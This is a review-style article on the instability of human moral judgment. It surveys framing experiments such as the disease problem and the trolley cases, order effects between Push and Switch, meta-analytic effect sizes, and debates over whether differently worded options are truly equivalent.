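# Instability of human moral judgment under framing, order and outcome effects

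## What counts as instability and how it is measured

A moral judgment is a person's verdict that an act or an agent is right, wrong, permissible, blameworthy or deserving of punishment. Such verdicts can change while the conduct being judged stays the same. In the hypothetical case called Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man instead. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested two wordings of this choice, one about saving the five and the other about killing the one. People agreed more readily with turning the trolley when they read about saving. The two wordings carried the same information, and Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, stresses that all the participants knew five would live and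 one would die. The effects of wording and order in these experiments were not always large, and sometimes they did not appear.

Instability matters to moral philosophers because they test general theories against verdicts on particular cases. Hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may cut up one healthy visitor to provide organs for five patients, and this counts against any theory that allows it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) note in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that the philosopher W. D. Ross called such verdicts the "data of ethics". Philosophers usually work with these data by reflective equilibrium, in which they revise verdicts and principles until the two fit together. They cannot fit if the same person gives incompatible verdicts on the same act. AI developers also rely on people's recognition of good conduct when they train models towards outputs that people approve of, and errors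 in that approval can carry over into the model.

### Which changes count

Some answers to moral dilemmas are not moral judgments. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled the published experiments on one kind of wording effect. They excluded studies that asked participants only for a choice or a preference. They also excluded bargaining games in which participants accept or refuse an offer, because something other than a moral verdict may drive the refusal. They left out patients' decisions about their own treatment but included decisions made on someone else's behalf.

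A change in a moral judgment indicates a problem when a morally irrelevant factor caused it, meaning one that has no bearing on whether the act is right. The factor may concern the presentation, such as the order of the cases, or the judge or the judge's surroundings, such as a bad smell in the room. In Demaree-Cotton's example, someone who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley is committed to still thinking so when the case is described in a Scottish accent.

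No experiment can establish that a factor is morally irrelevant, because that is itself a moral claim. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by choosing factors that hardly anyone would defend as relevant. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe theirs as factors they assume philosophers would not endorse on reflection. This approach works well enough for order and, more arguably, for wording, but less well for the outcome of an act, since one can seriously hold that a drunk driver who kills a child deserves more blame than one who gets home safely.

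People also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a strong counter-argument. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore distinguish these changes from arbitrary ones.

### Switch and Push

Much of the research uses sacrificial dilemmas, hypothetical cases in which harming one person would save several. The best known are the trolley cases. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a passer-by standing next to the switch. This is the Switch case. Thomson compared it with the case that psychologists now call Push, in which the agent stands on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large man. Pushing him into the trolley's path would kill him and save the five. Schwitzgebel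 and Cushman's version replaces the man with a hiker wearing a heavy backpack, and their participants rated each act from 1, "extremely morally good", to 7, "extremely morally bad".

Both cases trade one life for five. Thomson held that the bystander may turn the trolley but that nobody may shove the man, and she looked for the difference in the means. Turning a trolley onto another track does not by itself infringe anyone's rights, since the bystander would have done the workman there no wrong if the trolley had missed him. Toppling a man off a footbridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. The doctrine of double effect, which Foot discussed at length, offers another way to separate the cases, holding that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect that one may not intend as an end or as a means. In Push, the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas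 in Switch the rescue would succeed even if the side track were empty.

Whether or not either explanation succeeds, a person who accepts Switch and rejects Push has judged two different acts and may have a principle for judging them differently, so this pattern is not instability. The person's judgment would be unstable if they accepted Switch when it came first but rejected it when it came after Push.

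### Noise and bias

If a case has a correct answer, judgments can miss it through bias, a systematic shift in one direction, or through noise, an unsystematic scatter that leaves some judgments too harsh and others too lenient. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judges to teams at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots miss in the same direction, so an onlooker can guess where the next one will land, while a noisy team's shots are widely scattered.

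The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the rule for combining the two to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

Suppose the correct blame rating for an act is 4 on a seven-point scale, and four judges rate it 5, 5, 7 and 7. Their errors are 1, 1, 3 and 3, so the mean squared error is 5. The mean rating is 6, so the bias is 2 and its square is 4. Each rating is one point from the mean, so the variance is 1. The mean squared error always equals the squared bias plus the variance, because deviations from the mean add up to zero, which makes the cross term zero.

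The split matters because averaging *n* independent judgments divides the noise variance by *n* but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging the ratings of a hundred judges like these four would reduce the expected squared error from 5 to 4.01, and no number of judges would bring it below 4.

Taking a majority vote reduces independent errors but not errors that all the judges share. If each of five judges independently gives the wrong verdict 15% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least three err together, which happens in about 2.7% of cases. Now suppose that the wording misleads all five judges in one case out of ten, and that they err independently as before in the rest. The majority's error rate rises to about 12.4%. A panel of a thousand judges would still be unanimously wrong in the tenth of cases where the wording misleads everyone.

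Whether a particular influence acts as bias or as noise can depend on how the researcher collects the judgments. If all five judges read the "kill" wording, they share its pull, and voting does nothing about it. If each judge gets one of the two wordings at random, the same pull separates the judges from one another, and in a large enough panel the difference averages out to something in between. (The in-between verdict need not be the right one.)

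These calculations assume a correct answer, and ethics has no agreed list to check against. Inconsistency is easier to measure because it requires no such list. Kahneman recommends a noise audit, in which people who do the same job judge the same case and the auditor looks only at the spread of their judgments. The ratings 5, 5, 7 and 7 have a variance of 1 whether the right answer is 4 or 6. Similar reasoning gives a minimum for bias. If the mean rating of an act is 3 under one wording and 5 under an equivalent one, at least one of the means is off by a point or more, wherever the correct rating lies. Demaree-Cotton likewise points out that when someone's yes-or-no verdicts contradict each other, at least one is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which. Consistent judgments are not necessarily correct, since a person can give the same wrong answer every time.

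Kahneman is mainly interested in differences between people. He defines noise as unwanted variability, which includes judges giving very different sentences for the same crime but not film reviewers disagreeing about a film. But two people can disagree about capital punishment for thirty years while each holds a stable opinion. To find instability, researchers need to know what the same person would say under other conditions.

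### Comparing people and comparing answers

Most framing experiments cannot directly show whether a person would judge two versions of a case differently, because each participant sees only one. In this between-subjects design, researchers assign participants to versions at random and compare the groups' judgments. A difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the version they read.

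Demaree-Cotton uses a hypothetical example to try to infer how many individuals a change of wording affects. If 90% of people call an act right under wording A and only 20% do so under wording B, she reasons, then 70 of every 100 would have answered differently had they read the other wording. This assumes that nobody would call the act wrong under A but right under B. If ten in every hundred would, then eighty must switch the other way to produce the same percentages, and the answers of ninety people depend on the wording. So 70 is a minimum. An even split under both wordings is compatible with nobody changing and with everybody changing. McDonald and colleagues object to her inference on related grounds, adding that a difference between groups hides how much people vary in their susceptibility. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, conclude that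 between-subjects experiments alone cannot accurately estimate how far framing effects extend.

In a within-subjects design, the same people judge every version, so researchers can count who changed their answer and in which direction. However, a participant who recognises the case may repeat the earlier answer to look consistent, which would make the effect seem smaller than it is. Some people would also have answered differently the second time even if the wording had stayed the same, so a fair test needs a comparison group that reads one wording twice. To study order effects, researchers usually give different orders to different groups, because nobody who has already read Push can judge Switch as if for the first time.

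### Reading the numbers

Experiments use different scales, so researchers compare them by converting the results to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a *d* of 0.5 is a difference of 0.75 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

More concretely, *d* can be converted into the probability that a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group. This probability is 50% when there is no effect, about 56% when *d* = 0.22, and about 64% when *d* = 0.50. These figures assume that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. In units of that standard deviation, the difference between the two people's scores has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability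 is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *d*/√2.

Neither percentage is the share of people whose verdict changed. A *d* of 0.50 could come from a modest shift in everybody or a large shift in a minority, and the group averages would look the same. A *d* from a between-subjects experiment also can't be compared directly with one from a within-subjects experiment. McDonald and colleagues point out that the within-subjects *d* is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation of individual changes, which is different from the between-subjects divisor.

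Published effects also tend to be too large. A study that finds a strong effect is more likely to get into a journal than one that finds a weak one, and this publication bias inflates any average of published results. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true value. If the small studies with weak results are missing, they were probably never published. Statisticians can estimate what the missing studies would have reported and recalculate the average with those estimates included, but the corrected average is only as good as the guess about what is missing.

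The standard measure of stability over time is the test-retest correlation. Researchers ask the same people the same questions on two occasions and correlate the answers. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of answers line up perfectly, and 0 means that the first set does not help predict the second, at least linearly. Psychologists who design tests often treat anything above 0.70 as adequate, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe this threshold as only a convention. But if every participant became exactly one point harsher between the two sessions, the correlation would still be 1, even though some of them would have gone from approving of an act to condemning it. Researchers therefore have to count reversed verdicts separately.

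## Describing the same choice as lives saved or lives lost

The best-known framing experiment is about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programs to combat the disease, A and B, and another group of 155 chose between programs C and D.

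| Program | Outcome | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

Programs A and C are the same program, since if 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die. Programs B and D are the same gamble. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either option. Someone who dislikes gambling with lives can reasonably take the sure option. But nobody can consistently prefer A to B and D to C. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to judging the heights of two mountains, where which one is taller should not change when the observer moves.

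This is a valence framing effect, in which people judge the same outcomes differently depending on whether those outcomes are described as gains or losses. Tversky and Kahneman also observed it in university faculty and physicians, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found substantial framing effects among philosophers who were given a version of the problem.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

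Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people evaluate options by their gains and losses from a reference point, not by their final outcomes, and the wording can move that point. If program A will "save" 200 people, the natural reference point is that all 600 die, so the survivors are a gain. If 400 people "will die" under program C, the reference point is that everyone is alive, so the deaths are a loss.

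Under the theory, each further life saved or lost also counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving *x* lives has a value of √*x* and losing *x* lives has a value of −√*x*. Program A is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while B is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so people choose the sure option. Program C is worth −√400, or −20, while D is worth two thirds of −√600, or about −16.3, so they choose the gamble. This explanation does not depend on prospect theory's other well-known claim, that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, because doubling the weight of every loss would double the values of both C and D and leave D ahead.

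How people weigh probabilities also contributes to the effect. In prospect theory, the value of an outcome is multiplied by a decision weight, and moderate and high probabilities get less weight than they should, so outcomes that are certain stand out. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problems, most respondents thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100. Yet most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100, although these are the same options with both probabilities divided by ten.

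In another version, lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a 10% probability. If it did, 75 people would certainly die under one program, and there was an 80% chance that 100 would die under the other. Overall, this is again a choice between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100, but respondents now chose as they had when the loss was certain. Tversky and Kahneman think respondents ignored the possibility that nobody was at risk. All these versions describe the outcomes as lives lost, so redescribing a choice can reverse people's preferences without a switch between lives saved and lives lost.

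### How large the effect is

The original result was unusually strong. The gap between 72% and 22% corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 1.2, using the standard conversion from odds ratios. To find the typical size of the effect, McDonald and colleagues narrowed 3,613 articles down to 109, which contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment had to present a moral matter, such as harm, unfairness, dishonesty or disloyalty, in a positive and a negative version with the same expected value. They excluded experiments that changed the facts, such as by putting fifteen workers in the trolley's path instead of five, and experiments that changed the participants' mood.

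The between-subjects experiments gave an average *d* of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57), but their results varied widely. About 80% of this variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error, and the underlying effects had a standard deviation of roughly 0.32. If those effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between about −0.1 and 1.1, so some moral cases should show no framing effect, or even a slight one in the opposite direction.

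Most of the moderators that McDonald and colleagues tested explain little of this. The average effect size was 0.52 for students and 0.46 for other people, and 0.50 both online and in person. It was 0.51 for cases that put human lives at risk and 0.43 for cases that did not, but only 25 effect sizes came from the second group. None of these differences was statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues had also planned to test for gender, but too many studies did not report it.

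The average effect size was larger for the original disease problem (0.55) than for all other scenarios (0.46). Of the 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from modified versions, which changed the number of lives or replaced the disease with another catastrophe. The modified versions averaged 0.53, so the remaining 36 effect sizes must average well below 0.46. Their average is about 0.3 if every effect size is weighted equally, but this is a rough calculation, and McDonald and colleagues' own weighting would change it. Their meta-analysis provides good evidence about the disease problem and its variants, but much less about other moral cases.

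The disease problem may also not elicit a moral judgment, since participants say only which program they favour. McDonald and colleagues seem to have counted it as moral because it concerns other people's lives, although their criteria exclude studies that measure only preferences. But a person can favour program A and still think it permissible to adopt program B.

Publication bias probably inflates the average too. Few small studies reported weak effects, and many results clustered at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals selected significant results, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they got them. They corrected for this with a method called trim-and-fill, which added 93 hypothetical studies to make the spread of results symmetrical. The estimate fell to 0.22 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). This correction goes too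 far if small studies found larger effects for some other reason, such as more striking materials.

Nineteen of the articles used within-subjects designs, and their average was 0.67, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.89. This does not mean that the effect is larger when people see both versions. If the scores are equally spread under both wordings, the two kinds of *d* are related by

*d* within = *d* between / √(2(1 − *r*))

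where *r* is the correlation between people's answers to the two versions. With a correlation of 0.72, the same shift in ratings gives 0.50 by one measure and 0.67 by the other. The within-subjects results do suggest that people often fail to notice, or do not mind, that they are answering the same question twice.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of moral framing effects within subjects. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, which is a narrower claim than that moral judgment is generally unreliable. They also describe all earlier research on moral framing as between-subjects. This is hard to reconcile with the nineteen articles in the meta-analysis, especially since Sinnott-Armstrong worked on both papers. The two papers presumably differ on which studies count as moral.

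### Changing the moral word

Researchers also differ in whether they ask if an act is wrong, forbidden or blameworthy, and they then compare their findings. To test whether such comparisons are valid, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, had 740 people online read fifteen short cases and rate, from 1 to 9, their agreement with a statement condemning the act in each. The statement used one of four adjectives, with or without "morally" in front of it, and each participant saw the same wording throughout.

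The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The largest gap was about a third of a point on a nine-point scale, and the choice of adjective accounted for about 2% of the variance. Adding "morally" made people slightly more lenient, lowering the average from 5.76 to 5.57.

The adjective had no detectable effect on judgments of deceit, but it affected judgments of disgusting acts and of offences without a victim, such as incest and cannibalism. Participants rated the victimless offences at 6.17 when the adjective was "wrong" and 5.60 when it was "blameworthy". For the disgusting acts, the ratings were 4.00 and 3.42. Because these averages stay on the same side of the scale's midpoint, O'Hara and colleagues conclude that the wording changed how strongly people condemned an act but not whether they condemned it. However,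 some individuals could have crossed the midpoint without the averages showing it.

In the trolley cases, participants who read Switch first and saw the plain word "blameworthy" did not rate pushing the man significantly worse than turning the trolley. This result comes from a small subgroup and an interaction between four variables, so it may well be a fluke.

These differences are also not clearly inconsistencies. Someone who gives a patient the wrong medicine because the bottle was mislabelled has arguably done the wrong thing without deserving blame. Participants who give different ratings for "wrong" and "blameworthy" may simply be responding to the words' different meanings.

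### Whether the two descriptions are equivalent

Critics have raised a similar doubt about the disease problem. The description of program A covers only 200 of the 600 people, and the description of program C covers only the other 400, while both gambles are described in full. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) makes this point and reports that adding the missing information to the sure option radically changes the effect.

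The psychologist David Mandel argues that people fill in the gap by reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". People often use numbers this way in ordinary speech. A woman who says she has twenty pounds to lend is not lying if she has thirty. On this reading, program A saves at least 200 people, while under program C at least 400 die, so at most 200 are saved. The gambles, B and D, each save 200 on average. Someone who wanted to save as many people as possible would therefore choose A over B and D over C.

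Mandel tested this by giving 147 people a similar problem, in which 600 people were at risk in a war-torn region, and asking how they had understood the number. Most (64%) said "at least" and 30% said "exactly". Only those who said "at least" showed a framing effect. But Mandel asked about the number after participants had made their choice, so some may have picked the reading that best justified it.

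He also ran an experiment in which he inserted the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the sure option when it was described as lives saved and 26% when it was described as deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. Each condition had only about 38 people, and the reduction in the framing effect was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn includes "exactly" when he runs the problem in his classes each year. Over two years, 63% of his students chose to save 200 lives for sure, but only 25% chose to let 400 people die for sure. This difference is a *d* of about 0.9, so McDonald and colleagues' corrected figure of 0.22 looks too low for the disease problem itself, though it may be accurate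 for moral framing more broadly.

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to describe both options in full. Several earlier studies did this and found that the framing effect typically disappeared, but most of them were small. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested this with a much larger sample of 1,697 US adults. Each participant chose between a sure option and a gamble in four scenarios, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay varied whether the descriptions mentioned the good part of each outcome, the bad part or both. The table shows how often people chose the gamble under some of these combinations, with "saved" and "die" standing for the gain and loss wordings in all four scenarios.

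| Parts of the outcomes described | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: half of the sure option, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| All of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Good part of the sure option, bad part of the gamble | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Bad part of the sure option, good part of the gamble | 62.0% | 82.3% |

The frame made a difference of 23.7 percentage points with the standard wording and about 10 points, roughly two fifths as much, with complete descriptions. It is hard to attribute the remaining effect to people reading the numbers as "at least" that many, because the complete descriptions covered what would happen to everyone. Selective description had a larger influence than the choice between "saved" and "die". Under the "saved" wording alone, the share choosing the gamble ranged from 11.3% to 62.0% depending on which half of each outcome people read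 about. Much of the classic framing effect therefore seems to come from what the descriptions leave out.

These results are only indirect evidence about moral judgment. Only one of the four scenarios puts human lives at risk, and DeKay asked participants to choose an option, not to judge whether it was right. The effect with complete descriptions was significant in three of the four scenarios.

The framing effect that remains when both options are completely described is also hard for the leading theories to explain. Prospect theory does not specify how people interpret a phrase like "400 people will not be saved". Its main rival, fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people reduce the numbers to a simple gist, such as "some people will be saved" versus "some or none will be saved". None of the versions DeKay tested predicts this effect.

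In the best-fitting model, the word "not" softens a phrase. "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", which makes the sure option more attractive in the "saved" version. "200 people will not die" likewise sounds less good than "no people will die", which makes the sure option less attractive in the "die" version. DeKay added this model after the preregistration and estimated the strength of the softening from the data, although the model also did well on his earlier samples. If the model is right, people's choices depended partly on where the word "not" appeared, which is morally irrelevant.

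Complete descriptions do not answer every version of the objection, because a speaker's choice of words can also convey information. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation is probably recommending it, while one who says that 10% die is probably more doubtful. McDonald and colleagues cite Sher and McKenzie among the critics who question whether logically equivalent frames convey the same information. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) makes the related argument that the wording of the disease problem communicates a reference point from speaker to listener, and that prospect theory leaves this out because it considers the decision-maker in isolation.

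In an experiment such hints carry no information, since chance determines which version a participant reads. But participants do not usually know this, and the habit of taking hints may serve them well elsewhere. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes errors, which violate a norm of rationality in a contrived experiment, from mistakes, which have consequences under natural conditions. People can make errors without being prone to mistakes. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to show case by case that the frames are not equivalent. They add that the measured effects would be the same size either way.

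The appeal to hints is more convincing for choices than for moral verdicts. A patient has good reason to take a hint from a surgeon's wording, because the surgeon knows more about the operation. In Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley experiments, participants knew who would live and who would die under either wording. The author of a questionnaire has no special knowledge of whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five, so a participant who takes a hint from the wording is letting a stranger's apparent opinion decide their answer.

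## The order in which cases are judged

People judge Switch more harshly when they have just judged Push than when they judge Switch first, even though the description of Switch is the same. But judging Switch first hardly changes what people think of Push.

Petrinovich and O'Neill's data from 1996 already show this pattern. In one set of cases, participants judged Switch either before or after two medical cases in which a healthy person dies so that five patients can live. On a scale from −5 to +5, agreement with turning the trolley averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came last, while the medical cases got nearly the same ratings in both orders. Petrinovich and O'Neill tested for an order effect in this set and found none, but Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found the drop when they reanalysed the ratings case by case. In another set,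 which included Push, order again affected the ratings of Switch but not those of Push.

In *An experimental investigation of emotions and reasoning in the trolley problem*, Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) found that 94% of people accepted turning the trolley when Switch came first, but only 78% did when it came after Push. The share who accepted pushing the man was similar in both orders (46% and 48%). In *The role of moral commitments in moral judgment*, Lombrozo (2009) found the same drop in Switch while studying something else, and did not discuss it further.

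Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 people in Göttingen. A runaway train threatens three workers, and each of five cases describes a different way of saving them that kills one other person. The cases change in small steps from Push, through a trapdoor and two kinds of diverted train, to Switch. Half the participants read them in that order and half in reverse. They rated from 1 to 6 whether the agent should act. Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, a *d* of about 0.95. Roughly seven in ten people approved of turning the train when they read Switch first, and roughly three in ten when they read it last. Push averaged 2.16 in both positions.

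Another hundred students each rated only one of the five cases, and the average rating for Switch was 4.45. The people who started with Switch gave it similar ratings, so starting with Push changed the verdict. This does not mean that the verdict on Switch alone is the correct one. Of the 20 participants who began by rejecting the push, 17 ended by rejecting the switch as well.

The effect is smaller when people judge only two cases. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, found that ratings of Switch fell from 4.40 to 3.51 when it came after Push. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, repeated the experiment with 162 new participants. The effect size was about *d* = 0.6 in both studies. Wiegmann and colleagues suspect that the small steps in their five-case sequence made it hard for participants to see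 any case as fundamentally different from the one before, but they did not test this directly.

### Why Push changes the verdict on Switch

People may want their answers to match, so someone who has just refused to kill one person to save several may feel bound to refuse again. But approving of Switch first does not make people more willing to push the man, as it should if consistency were the whole explanation. Wiegmann and Waldmann attribute to Schwitzgebel and Cushman a version in which emotion makes people hold their verdict on Push more strongly, so that verdict prevails when the two conflict.

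If the order effect depends on how strongly people hold their opinions, making them surer about Switch and less sure about Push should reverse the influence. Wiegmann and Waldmann tried to do this by raising the number of lives saved from three to 1,000. When judged first, Switch now averaged 4.94, close to the top of the scale, and Push averaged 3.08, close to the middle. Switch still fell to 3.66 when it followed Push, and Push did not rise significantly when it followed Switch. This is evidence against the strength explanation, but it is not conclusive, because the ratings of Push were widely spread and an average near the middle can come from people who strongly disagree with one another.

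Explaining order effects by a wish for consistency also seems to require that people have already given an answer. But Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, found that reading Push without judging it lowered participants' ratings of Switch as much as judging it did, though those who only read it may have judged it silently.

Emotion alone might also explain why judging Push first affects judgments of Switch, but not the reverse. According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of shoving a man to his death triggers an automatic aversion, while Switch mostly prompts people to weigh costs and benefits. If the aversion lingers, it should make the next case look worse too. Weighing costs and benefits in Switch first would not prevent the aversion to Push.

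If this explanation is right, other upsetting stories should also lower the ratings of Switch. Wiegmann and Okan gave some participants a story about a brother and sister who have sex, and others a newspaper report about a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual child online. Push lowered the ratings of Switch from 4.02 to 3.28, but neither story changed them. The stories may have been less upsetting than Push, or upsetting in a different way. But in a further experiment, Wiegmann and Okan used a version of Push in which killing the man saves nobody, which ought to be at least as repellent. Switch averaged 4.26 after this version and 4.40 on its own, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

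Mihailov and colleagues replaced the shove with a trapdoor, through which the agent dropped the man by remote control. Participants still rated the two cases further apart when Switch came first, but ratings of Switch were only 0.30 points lower when it came second, and this difference was not significant. Mihailov and colleagues count this against the emotional explanation, because some effect of order remained without the shove. However, the emotional explanation also implies a weaker effect after a less upsetting case.

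Wiegmann and Waldmann propose instead that the first case affects which part of the second case people notice. In Push, the man is the means of stopping the train, so the events form a single chain from the push to the death to the rescue. People can think about the push and the death without considering the rescue, but they can't trace the chain from the push to the rescue without considering the death. In Switch, the agent's act leads to the rescue and to the death on the side track by separate paths, so people can think about either outcome without the other.

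By default, most people focus on the rescue in Switch and on the death in Push. Someone who has just read Push has the path from act to death in mind, finds a similar path in Switch and judges Switch more harshly. Reading Switch first draws attention to a path from act to rescue that does not run through a death. Push has no such path, so the judgment of Push does not change. The first case therefore changes the verdict on the second only if the second contains the path the first one highlighted and people rate the two cases differently to begin with.

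To test this, Wiegmann and Waldmann invented a case called PosPush, in which the agent pushes three people off the track to safety. The train then kills someone further along, whom the three people's bodies would otherwise have protected. PosPush is a single chain like Push, but the rescue comes before the death. The table gives the average ratings from their experiments, again on a scale from 1 to 6.

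| Case rated | Other case in the pair | Rated first | Rated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Push | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | PosPush | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| PosPush | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Push | PosPush | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| PosPush | Push | 4.27 | 4.34 |

As predicted, only ratings of Switch changed, although their rise after PosPush fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.07). The most informative pairing is Push with PosPush, which people rate more than two points apart, and which both involve physically pushing people and trading one life for three. Lingering aversion from Push should have lowered ratings of PosPush, and so should a wish to treat equal trade-offs equally, but neither case affected ratings of the other.

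The pattern also appeared outside trolley cases. In one story, a bystander either scares a shark away from three swimmers and towards a fourth, or shoots a man on the pier so that he falls in and the shark eats him instead. Across three such stories, ratings of the cases built like Switch fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when they came after a case built like Push. The cases built like Push averaged 2.60 when they came first and 2.69 when second.

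In their last experiment, Wiegmann and Waldmann asked people to rate each act from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). Switch averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push, while Push averaged about 2.5 in either order. So people saw Switch as closer to killing after Push. This may be why they judged it more harshly, but judging it more harshly may also have made them readier to call it killing.

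Some results fit the causal explanation less well. The version of Push that saves nobody has a clear causal path from the act to a death, so it should have lowered ratings of Switch, but it did not. Perhaps people compare two cases only if both trade some lives for others, but this is an extra assumption.

Mihailov and colleagues found a bigger problem when they replaced the people with teacups. In their version of Switch, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and the agent can divert it towards a single cup. In their version of Push, he can stop a toy truck by throwing a cup at it. These cases have the same causal structures as the originals but presumably arouse almost no emotion, so the causal explanation predicts the usual one-way effect and the emotional explanation predicts none.

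Neither prediction held consistently. Order made no difference when 333 people judged whether the agent had broken a household rule against breaking teacups. It did matter when 311 others judged whether he should act. They found diverting the train less acceptable if they had first read about throwing a cup (*d* = 0.45), and throwing a cup more acceptable if they had first read about diverting the train (*d* = 0.27). The difference is not simply due to asking about a rule, because in a later experiment with human victims, participants were somewhat more likely to say that the agent in Switch had broken the rule against killing if they had read Push first.

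Mihailov and colleagues suggest that causal paths matter less when the things sacrificed have no moral status, and that the first answer may anchor the second. They call the two-way effect a puzzle and want to see it replicated. The effect looks like what a simple wish for consistency would produce when people hold neither verdict strongly.

In cases where lives are at stake, the causal explanation has made the best predictions and the explanation based on lingering emotion alone has made the worst. But Wiegmann co-wrote all three papers that tested these explanations, so replications by independent researchers would help.

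### Judgments about what counts for and against an act

A philosopher could give up on overall verdicts and rely on more basic judgments about what counts for or against an act. W. D. Ross thought that we can see what counts even when we cannot know what we ought to do all things considered. Philip Stratton-Lake suggests that these judgments may resist order effects. People who disagree about Switch could still all agree that the death of the one man counts against turning the trolley and that the survival of the five counts in favour.

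*Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017) reports three experiments that tested this, each with a clearer question than the last. The table shows how many people agreed that saving the five counts in favour of acting in Switch.

| Experiment | Switch first | Switch after Push |
|---|---|---|
| First (210 people) | 82% | 69% |
| Second (85 people) | 90% | 78% |
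| Third (201 people) | 93% | 75% |

The difference in the second experiment was not significant. In the third, participants read that a person can have moral reasons both for and against an act, then rated whether saving the five was "at least one moral reason" to act. Agreement that the bystander's death was a reason against acting also fell after Push, from 90% to 78%. This is odd, because reading about a man pushed to his death should, if anything, make the death in Switch stand out more.

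Andow cautiously concludes that order effects on judgments of relevance are minor and that it is now up to the critics to show otherwise. But in his third experiment, the average rating of the reason in favour fell from 5.06 to 4.18 on a six-point scale. That is a *d* of about 0.7, at least as large as the usual order effect on verdicts about Switch. Most people recognised both reasons in either order, but about a quarter of the participants in that experiment treated the same fact as a reason in one of their two cases and not in the other.

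### Whether the earlier case teaches people something

In most of these experiments, only the people who judge Switch second have read Push before they answer. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object that the two groups therefore differ in more than the order of the cases. A changed answer may mean that the earlier case taught people something, which Horne and Livengood call an updating effect. They distinguish this from a genuine ordering effect, which researchers can detect by showing everyone all the cases before asking for any judgment.

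They use this distinction against the argument that moral judgments are unreliable because order influences them. There is plenty of evidence of influence if the term includes updating, but updating is no reason for distrust, since people ought to change their minds when they learn something. The evidence for genuine ordering effects is thin. They add that if sensitivity to order were enough to make a judgment unreliable, perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning would be unreliable too. They claim only that updating by itself gives no reason to think judgments unreliable, not that judgments which show updating effects are reliable.

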